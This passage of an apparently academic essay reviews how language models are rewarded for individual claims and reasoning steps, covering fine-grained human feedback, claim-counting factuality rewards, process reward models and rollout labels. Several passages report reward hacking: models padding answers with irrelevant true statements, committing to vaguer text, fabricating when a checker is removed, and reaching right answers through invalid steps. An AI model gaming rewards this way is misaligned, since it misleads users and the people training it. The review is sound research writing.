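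A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

where V^μ(s) is the reward μ can expect from situation s onwards, and Q^μ(s, a) is the reward it can expect if the next step is a. If a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, its advantage is 0.3.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as an optimal step reward. The advantages along the answers of another policy π add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected true reward. Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy that earns the most advantage also earns the most true reward. Q-values don't have this property. A step that leaves the chance of success at 90 per cent has an advantage of zero but a Q-value of 0.9 each time, so rewarding Q-values can favour a policy that stays in states where success is likely. They construct a case where the policy favoured by Q-values falls short of the maximum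 reward by at least a third.

The policy used to compute the advantage can be any policy, including a bad one, which makes the advantage a strange measure of whether a step is right. Suppose a solver takes a valid step that switches from a routine calculation to a shorter, more demanding proof. If a weak model finishes the solution, the step lowers the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, so its advantage is −0.4. If a strong model finishes it, the chance rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and the advantage is +0.3. Both advantage functions lead to the same best policy, because a good solver makes up the difference at later steps, but one penalizes the valid step and the other rewards it.

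A lucky guess can also have a large advantage. A solver who correctly guesses that x is 5 improves the chance of success as much as one who derives it. In Brandom's terms, the guesser has made a true claim without being entitled to it, but the advantage function gives both steps the same value.

False steps can also score well if the model that finishes the solution tends to correct them. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer, and warns that such labels measure the completing model's potential rather than the step's correctness. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with positive scores are wrong, and requires a good step to be both correct and beneficial. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that predict success and for models that judge correctness. This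 distinction matters in the experiments on step scores.

In some tasks, success is closely tied to correctness. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the solution succeeds. If the prediction is accurate, can't be made from the solution by a shortcut, and depends closely on whether each step is right, the thoughts must contain information about the steps, so training on outcomes can favour thoughts that track errors. This guarantee weakens if wrong steps often lead to right answers.

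### Assigning credit and faulting a claim

A restaurant owner can work out from a year of tips that diners dislike the soup, even if no diner ever mentioned it. In doing so, the owner solves a credit assignment problem. Attributing a commitment is different, because it is something a person does to a speaker.

The scores for A, B and C show that a score can be essential evidence against a claim that the annotator never read. Without the 2 for A+B, the other two scores would leave open whether C is the only false claim or the only true one. With it, they show that C is the only false one. The annotator who scored A+B never read C, so she can't have faulted it.

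The annotators who did read C may well have faulted it. If they were counting true claims, each of them must have rejected one, and the calculation recovers a judgement that the scores didn't show. But annotators who found C long-winded could have given the same scores, and r̂ would be the same function. Jia and colleagues' theorem establishes that enough varied totals can predict how well a policy will do, but not whether anyone faulted this claim in C, or why.

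Someone who agrees with Haugeland might answer that annotators who regularly mark down answers containing C are sanctioning C, whether they know it or not. The sanction would then lie in their scoring as a whole, and no single comparison would express it. It would also depend on R, the limited set of candidate reward functions. Infinitely many reward functions fit a finite record of scores, as Brandom's gerrymandering objection would suggest, and the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the right one is in R, which is chosen by the developers rather than the annotators.

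A developer who looks at the fitted scores and concludes that the model is wrong about C faults the claim. She is the one who attributes the claim to the model, using the annotators' scores as evidence. Ordinary training doesn't require this step, since the algorithm can use r̂ without anyone looking at it.

Developers can also ask annotators to check what a preference model infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), an annotator chooses between two answers and then sees, in plain language, what the model would infer from her choice. She can affirm, edit or remove each inference. If she picked an answer for its accuracy and the model infers that she likes short answers, she can correct the inference before it affects the reward. But the inferences concern general preferences, so she could confirm that she values accuracy without saying that the sentence about carbon dioxide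 was false.

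## Experiments that mark which sentence is wrong

A mark on one sentence can show directly which claim an annotator rejected. Wu and colleagues introduced training on such marks in 2023. They gave T5-large, a language model that was small even then, ambiguous factual questions and Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. They used 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions to teach the model to imitate human-written answers. The model answered the rest, and crowd workers who had passed a qualification task marked what was wrong with one answer to each question.

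### What the annotators marked

The annotators highlighted each faulty span, keeping it as short as possible, and gave it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable from the passages. They also listed the passage sentences the answer should have used but didn't, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. Wu and colleagues then grouped the errors into three categories. The first covers irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and the second covers incorrect or unverifiable facts. The third covers missing information and applies to the answer as a whole.

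Each span could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority. If a statement was both false and irrelevant to the user's question, the annotator would mark it as irrelevant without checking it, so the falsehood went unrecorded.

Two annotators independently marked each of 300 answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. About a third of the sentences used to train the factual reward model contained an error, and two people who marked a third of sentences at random would agree only about 57 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 85 per cent on whether an answer was complete. Because annotators agreed more on these larger units than on exact words,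 Wu and colleagues widened each mark to cover the whole unit. If an annotator highlights only the date in "France made the alliance in 1779 and sent money", the whole sentence counts as wrong, including the true part about the money.

### False claims and unsupported claims

The annotators labeled incorrect and unverifiable facts separately. To mark a fact incorrect, they had to enter the number of a passage sentence that contradicted it. They could mark a fact unverifiable only after checking every passage and finding no mention of it. Wu and colleagues later combined the two labels, reasoning that an annotator needs the passages to detect either kind of error.

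Suppose the passages state only that France and the American rebels made an alliance in 1778. If an answer dates the alliance to 1779, that sentence is false. If it adds that they signed the treaty in Paris, that sentence is true, but the passages don't support it. It lacks only entitlement, which a source would supply, yet both sentences get the same label, "has error".

There is a case for merging them in this task, because the model's job is to answer from the passages. Only the passages entitle it to make a claim, and both sentences go beyond what they support. But then the label doesn't measure truth, since a sentence that repeated a misprint from a passage would pass.

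### From a mark to a reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each category. One predicts whether each sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and another whether each sentence contains a factual error. Both return +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. During training, the reward for token number t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_j^k) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( P(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

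Here k indexes the three reward models and j indexes the segments into which model k divides the answer. T_j^k is the position of the last token in segment j, and 1(t = T_j^k) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's score is assigned to its last token. R_k(x, y, j) is that score, given the input x and the answer y. The weights w_k are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, scaled by β and computed for each token. In that term, a_t is the token, s_t is the text before it, and P and P_init are the token's probabilities under the current and initial policies.

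The learning algorithm then passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, shrinking it by at least 5 per cent for each token of distance. A token 20 places before the end of a false sentence therefore directly receives at most 36 per cent of the penalty, whether it belongs to that sentence or to the true one before it.

### Does marking errors work better than comparing answers?

A side experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of location. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that tend to provoke abuse, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. In one version, GPT-2 received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from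 a constant. Yet average toxicity (taking the worst of four samples for each prompt) fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and only to 0.130 with a single reward. Sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. The efficiency hypothesis predicts this result. Responsibility for claims can't explain it, because toxicity doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

For the question-answering task, the same annotators also gave ordinary preference judgments, judging all six pairs among four answers to each question. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

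On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the answers from fine-grained training overall in 30.5 per cent of cases and those from preference training in 24.5 per cent, and called the rest ties. That is 61 wins to 49, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten if the two methods were equally good. The results on particular faults are clearer. Fine-grained training produced fewer factual errors than preference training, and its answers were more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors, although its feedback did not mark which sentences were false, but it produced more irrelevance and repetition than the model it started from.

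The reward models also differed in accuracy. The one for completeness picked the right answer from a pair 70.9 per cent of the time, while the one trained on overall preference did so 57.2 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. Wu and colleagues see this as confirmation that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge. Part of the gap may arise because they generated the completeness pairs by automatically matching answers to passage sentences, and such labels are probably more regular than people's overall preferences.

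### The price of a false sentence

Because the formula adds the rewards together, a model can offset the penalty for a false sentence with other rewards. A false sentence with two relevant sub-sentences gains 0.3 for each and loses 0.5, for a total of 0.1. A true sentence with two irrelevant sub-sentences loses 0.3 for each and gains 0.5, for a total of −0.1. With these weights, the false sentence scores higher, leaving aside completeness and the penalty for changing probabilities.

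Wu and colleagues also trained models with different weights on relevance, keeping the weight on facts fixed. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for each setting.

| Weight on relevance | Answer length (middle setting = 100) | Sentences with no predicted factual error | Reward for the false, relevant sentence | Reward for the true, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
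| 0.4 | 76 | 76.0% | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 81.6% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 86.0% | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The penalty for a false sentence stayed the same, but the share of sentences with a predicted error rose from 14 to 24 per cent as the reward for relevance increased. Padding explains some of the difference, since the longer answers copy more from the passages and copied sentences are rarely wrong. The percentages also come from the reward model that the policy trained against, which classifies 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly and tends to make mistakes when a sentence rephrases a passage instead of copying it.

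Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the factual reward model, the share of error-free sentences on the development questions fell from 82.5 to 64.0 per cent, lower than the 73.5 per cent measured before reinforcement learning. The policy ignored the passages, answered directly and made things up. Without the relevance reward model, answers became three quarters longer as the policy copied out passages.

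Wu and colleagues present the adjustable weights as an advantage, because users have different needs. People also weigh the risk of error against other benefits before they speak. A doctor in an emergency may give a likely diagnosis at once, even when waiting would make it surer. But someone who is held responsible must still answer for an error afterwards, whatever benefits came with it. If a reporter's article contains nine useful facts and one false claim, her editor may be glad to have published it but will still print a correction. In Wu and colleagues' method, the false claim has no further consequences once the rewards have been added up and the weights adjusted.

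Someone who agrees with Haugeland could reply that a villager might enter the hut without a leaf and accept the beating because it was raining hard. The rule would still exist, even though she found it worth breaking. That seems right, so a penalty for falsehood is compatible with a norm against it in Haugeland's sense. But the penalty isn't enough for the kind of responsibility in which a speaker still has to answer for the claim after being penalized.

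The annotator's mark does better on the six tests than the reward derived from it. The mark identifies a claim and gives a rough reason, sometimes with the passage sentence that contradicts the claim. The policy gets only a number and the location, widened to a sentence. Neither the mark nor the number accounts for consequences, so if a second sentence draws a conclusion from a false first one, it gets a separate score. The number makes similar sentences less likely but doesn't change what anyone may rely on the model for. The model doesn't have to answer for the error, and it can't contest the number when the reward model is mistaken. The annotators received better feedback, since Wu and colleagues checked their work throughout and sent them comments on it.

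### Rewards that count claims

Many later developers replaced the annotators with language models that split an answer into claims, search for evidence and count how many claims the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · win

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number with support. The term "win" is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and μ set how much detail and general quality count. With λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, training raised the share of supported claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.0 to 68.1 per cent across six test sets. Supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0.

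This reward also penalizes false claims. An answer with nine supported claims and one false claim gets 9/11, or 0.82, from the first term. Without the false claim it would get 9/10, so including it lowers the score by 0.08. Winning the judge's preference adds 0.1, so if the false claim is what wins that preference, the policy gets a higher total reward by including it.

When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left out the judge and rewarded only accuracy and detail, the share of supported claims reached 74.5 per cent, but a separate judge preferred the new answers only 36.9 per cent of the time. The model had learned to add true general statements with little bearing on the question, which a claim-by-claim check does not penalise. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then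 gave many correct facts about immigration law.

These methods check each claim but return one number for the whole answer, which doesn't show the policy which claim failed. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes this problem in a model that writes database queries. When only the selected column is wrong and other rewards are high, training can reinforce the entire query, including the wrong column.

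### All or nothing

A developer can rule out the trade by giving no reward to an answer that contains any error. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. This reward penalizes false claims but not merely unsupported ones. In biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were wrong or unsupported. On short questions from one test set, the trained model said it didn't know 55.2 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent.

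The reward is the same for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so the model never loses reward by declining to answer. A penalty for departing from its original behaviour kept the model answering. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a stricter rule that withheld the reward if an answer contained even one unsupported sentence. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21.4 to 41.2 per cent. But the answers covered less of what the questions called for (a score of 0.334, down from 0.459) and made 11.7 claims on average, down from 16.0. In a second model, claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. When the Qwen model was rewarded only for coverage, it made 36.0 claims per answer, and only 9.7 per cent of its answers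 had no unsupported sentence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that when a checklist rewards content but does not penalise errors, answers get longer and make more claims, including incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues settled on a weighted sum that gives 0.5 for full support, up to 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for a judge's preference. Coverage recovered to 0.499, and 27.3 per cent of answers were fully supported. But coverage and preference can again make up for missing support, since an unsupported answer that covers everything and pleases the judge scores 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that earns nothing for either.

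A model can also avoid penalties by committing to less. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that rewarding a model for the share of its claims that were supported led to vaguer, higher-level text, which is hard to fault because it says little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, adds a penalty for captions that keep offering alternatives, such as two colours for one object. It allows a few alternatives, and more in longer captions, because some uncertainty is legitimate.

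An all-or-nothing reward penalizes a false sentence more heavily than Wu and colleagues' summed reward does, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, so the true sentences in the answer lose their reward too.

### Penalising only the wrong words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, tried to keep both the location of an error and the penalty for it. In a test of financial questions, wrong tokens made up only 2.77 per cent of an average answer. Their method looks for the smallest part of a claim that makes it wrong. If an answer is right that a company's revenue fell but wrong that it fell by 11.4%, only the figure "11.4%" receives −1, and nothing else in the answer can cancel that penalty. Tokens in supported claims share a positive reward equal in size to the total penalty, so that the model moves towards what it got right instead of saying less.

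On the financial questions, the token method raised the share of answers without any error from 34.6 to 92.5 per cent. Rewarding the whole answer for its proportion of correct claims did nearly as well, at 91.7 per cent. The two methods differed more in how much information the answers kept, with the token method scoring 57.9 out of 100 and the whole-answer reward 51.1, though on another test set the whole-answer reward kept slightly more. Both the exact location of the penalty and the reward for supported tokens mattered. When Li and colleagues penalised the entire claim instead of the wrong part, error-free answers fell to 82.4 per cent and the information score to 46.8. Without the reward for supported tokens, the figures were 78.2 per cent and 36.1.

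They also added errors to the labels on purpose. Leaving a fifth of the wrong tokens unmarked lowered the share of error-free answers to 87.5 per cent. Marking a fifth of the correct tokens as wrong did more harm, lowering the share to 76.5 per cent.

### When the checker is wrong

Automatic checkers often mark correct claims as wrong. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that a widely used checker had already judged. The two agreed on 78 per cent. Wu and colleagues' annotators, who worked from a fixed set of passages rather than search results, agreed more often. Among the claims on which the two people agreed, 97 per cent of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65 per cent of its rejections were. A model trained on its verdicts would often lose reward for claims that the evidence supports.

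The checker also gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. BALTO likewise uses a single label for "unsupported or contradicted" claims, so combining the two, as Wu and colleagues did in 2023, is still standard. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training a large model, makes an exception for claims that have no source of their own but follow from something the answer has already established. Jill does something similar when she stars "coloured" because Tom is entitled to "red".

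Amatya and colleagues then trained the same Llama model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. None fully reproduced its published results. On their common tests, none clearly beat the untrained model, except for one small gain and a method that scored well on precision by giving one-word answers. One method used the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but with about a tenth of the original training, so the large gains reported for it may still be real. Another, FactAlign, labels individual sentences as well as whole answers, which makes it the closest to Wu and colleagues' marks. Its released model beat its starting point by 2.68 points on a combined measure of accuracy and detail, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained without part of the original data lost 2.64 points. Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the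 training method did.

### Claims the model can qualify or take back

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had a model list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. They first trained it to give high confidence to supported claims, about 0.5 to claims with inconclusive evidence and close to 0 to unsupported ones. This preserves some of the distinction between inconclusive and unsupported claims that a single error label loses. They then rewarded accuracy: a correct claim gained 0.4 and an incorrect one lost 0.6, so a claim was worth making only if it had a better than 60 per cent chance of being right. They applied this reward to the words of the claims and not to the confidence figures, because a combined reward had made the model confident about everything.

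The model leaves claims below a chosen confidence out of its final answer and prints its confidence beside each remaining claim. In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 per cent, but the confidence figures were less reliable than the original model's. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189. A 0.6 beside a date still marks that claim as weaker, much as "probably" would.

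In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the internal activity of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and flag claims that were probably false. The model then received each flagged claim in a separate context and had to maintain, retract or correct it. Another probe scored the retractions, a further one scored the corrections, and the training reward included these scores. Neither of these two probes rewarded the model for maintaining a correct claim, although roughly one flag in seven was a false alarm.

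With the whole system running, the model made 58 per cent fewer false claims. Only 10 points of that reduction came from changes in what the trained model wrote unprompted, and it still made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before. Another 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting them while the model was still writing, after which it made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The probes caught 56 per cent of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled 42 per cent.

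## Experiments that score each step of reasoning

A checker that catches every false claim can still miss a bad inference. Wu and colleagues illustrate their rewards with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there, and its second gives the reason that water boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets −0.5 for factual accuracy, and the second, which is true, gets +0.5. But a lower boiling point is a good reason to expect water to boil sooner, so the second sentence is evidence against the first, and neither reward reflects that.

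Suppose the model had written, "Mountain air is colder than air at sea level. So water boils sooner in the mountains." Both sentences are true, so both would get +0.5, although cold air does not make water boil sooner.

Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a chain of reasoning, can catch this fault. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before. By that definition, the sentence beginning "So" is erroneous even though it is true. Marking it as an error supplies the penalty for a bad inference that MacFarlane found missing from Brandom's game. But the label "wrong" alone doesn't show whether a step's conclusion is false or merely unsupported. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) narrows this down. It writes out each step's supporting facts, the rule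 it applies and its conclusion, then labels the step by whether it is valid given the earlier ones.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of process supervision with outcome supervision, which is based only on the final answer. The team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers calculated that he uses six a day, then reached the right answer, 12, by writing that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplying by two.

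To count such cases, people checked the steps of 200 solutions with right answers from each model. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. One model learned to imitate solutions written by people. Another began with five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model made 96 attempts at a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

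| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

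Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, and it used a few tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. However, more of those right answers rested on bad steps. The trace error rates are rough estimates. The rate of 11.4 per cent, for example, would be 4.8 per cent if both checkers had to find a mistake and 18.0 per cent if one was enough.

Imitation shows a model good steps but doesn't point out mistakes in the model's own steps. Only the reward model in the last row learned from people who did, by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. That reward model's trace error of 3.5 per cent is too close to the 4.4 per cent for checking answers to show that marking mistakes in steps works better.

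The reward model trained on final answers had also learned a good deal about steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Jia and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the finding, since scores for whole answers can carry information about their parts. Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics, where bad conduct can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

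### People label 800,000 steps

OpenAI then collected far more step labels on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model built on GPT-4 write solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The labellers called a step positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A step that met every condition except the last was neutral, and any other step was negative. A correct step could therefore be negative if it relied on a calculation that was hard to check. In Brandom's terms, the labellers required entitlement as well as truth, and the entitlement had to be shown in writing. They had the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour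 one method. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least three quarters of 30 test questions.

Most of the solutions the labellers saw had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current reward model. Only 14 per cent of the solutions reached the right answer, but 73 per cent of the steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, favouring highly rated wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random.

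In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. It is also hard to say what a correct step is after that point. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a solver who calculates x = 2 when x is 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Jill, the scorekeeper in MacFarlane's example, would take away the solver's entitlement to x = 2 and to everything that rests on it, without calling the later inferences bad. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, including any that never used the wrong value.

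Lightman and colleagues then trained a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct, and an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is correct. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with 100 solutions per question, the process model chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

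These two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels, all with the same solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment, which is also the explanation under the efficiency hypothesis. They also think that Uesato and colleagues found little difference because that study had few step labels.

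A solution's score also depends on how the step scores are combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the steps are correct, so one bad step can sharply lower the total. A solution with ten steps at 0.9 scores 0.35, while one with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores 0.18, although its average is slightly higher. Wu and colleagues add the rewards instead, so a few good sentences can make up for a bad one.

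But Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions any further, so the labels had no effect on it. They used the scores only to choose among its solutions. Errors in one solution did not affect how the next was judged, whereas the editor in the earlier example, by asking a careless reporter for a second source, changed what the reporter could get printed next time.

### Labels from finishing the solution many times

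People who can judge competition mathematics are expensive, so developers looked for step labels that need only the final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, devised a method that many later projects adopted:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after one step, and have a language model, the completer, finish it several times. Each attempt is a rollout.
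3. Compare the final answers with the known one. A hard label is 1 if any rollout is right and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the fraction that are right.
4. Repeat this for every step, and train a reward model to predict the labels.

If three of eight rollouts from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. Training on such scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8 and 31.3 per cent. These experiments, unlike Lightman and colleagues', used the step scores to train the model that wrote the steps.

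These labels measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer, which on easy problems often matches its correctness. When the researchers labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, the hard labels matched theirs 86 per cent of the time with four rollouts, but less often with more. This decline is to be expected, because each extra rollout gives a false step another chance to pass. If a completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34 per cent with four rollouts, 57 per cent with eight and about 97 per cent with 32. The line about two days in a day would pass almost every time, because the solution has already reached 12.

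Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used binary search to reduce the number of rollouts the method needs. They start rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They then repeat the process on that half. A 16-step solution takes four rounds of rollouts instead of 16, and they collected over 1.5 million labels. But if even one rollout recovers by luck from a false step in the first half, the search moves to the second half and misses that step.

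Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) compared three sources of training labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source, then tested how often it picked a right answer from eight solutions and how well it found the first error in a solution. The error-finding score, out of 100, combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

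| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers when choosing from eight | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. People's labels were the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and the worst for choosing answers. The differences in choosing answers were small, though, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent. A developer who tests reward models only by the answers they select will therefore tend to favour one that predicts success over one that judges steps.

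The error test comes from *ProcessBench*, for which experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the location of any errors in 3,400 solutions. They counted unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as errors, so a lucky guess can count as a wrong step. Among solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5 per cent of those for grade-school problems, 18.8 per cent for MATH, and 51.8 per cent for the hardest Olympiad-level set. On the hard problems, then, a right answer is weak evidence that the steps were right. When Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions with right answers but wrong steps, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8 per cent of cases, and one trained on PRM800K in 38.2 per cent.

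Zhang and colleagues also found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. These models had largely shifted from judging steps to judging outcomes. For their own reward model, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and a judge model agreed on where the first error was. This filter removed about 60 per cent of the data. The final 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained with further data, scored 73.5 for finding errors.

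### Why reasoning training turned to final answers

By then the most influential example of reasoning training had dropped step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the steps were sound. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

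DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because retraining them takes a lot of computing and because they are open to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, reports that the developers had tried process rewards early on but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

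Other experiments support both complaints. *ProcessBench* dropped about 30 per cent of its solutions because too few experts could agree on the first error, even with reference solutions. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' project, labellers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in a series of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. A policy rewarded for each acceptable step could learn to write many such steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to divide reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and to score the steps with judge models, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None worked on either dataset with any of the three model sizes.

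*VeriGate* (2026) sums up the trade: a check on the final answer is hard to cheat but gives no information about which steps helped, while a step scorer gives that information but can be biased and exploited. Several recent methods therefore let the final answer decide whether the steps count. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses

R = 0.10·F + 0.25·A + 0.75·A·S·(1 + 0.15·C)

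F is 1 if the format is right, and A is 1 if the final answer is right. S measures how well the steps match a reference, and C measures whether the last step agrees with the stated answer. If the answer is wrong, the total cannot exceed 0.10, however good the steps were. If the answer is right, perfect steps raise the total from 0.35 to about 1.21. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for writing code with the same kind of condition, rewarding the quality of reasoning only when the program works.

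The gate stops a policy from earning reward for elegant steps that lead to a wrong answer. It also treats a policy that reasons soundly until a slip in the last line the same as one that is wrong throughout. The policy is therefore not held responsible for each line separately, unlike a student whose examiner gives marks for method.

### What step scorers do now

Process reward models are still used both in training and to choose among a model's attempts, the two uses that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) identifies. *FunPRM* (2026) scores partial programs and picks the candidate with the highest average, so good parts can again make up for a bad one. It calls its number a correctness score but defines it as the likelihood of reaching a correct result. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will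 be correct.

*PRO-Step* (2026) judges correctness more directly, by checking whether each step in an answer is logically valid and whether retrieved passages support it. These are separate questions about whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim, and labelling false sentences as errors addresses only part of the second. But the method then uses its judgements to build pairs of better and worse outputs for training, so the policy still learns from preference comparisons.

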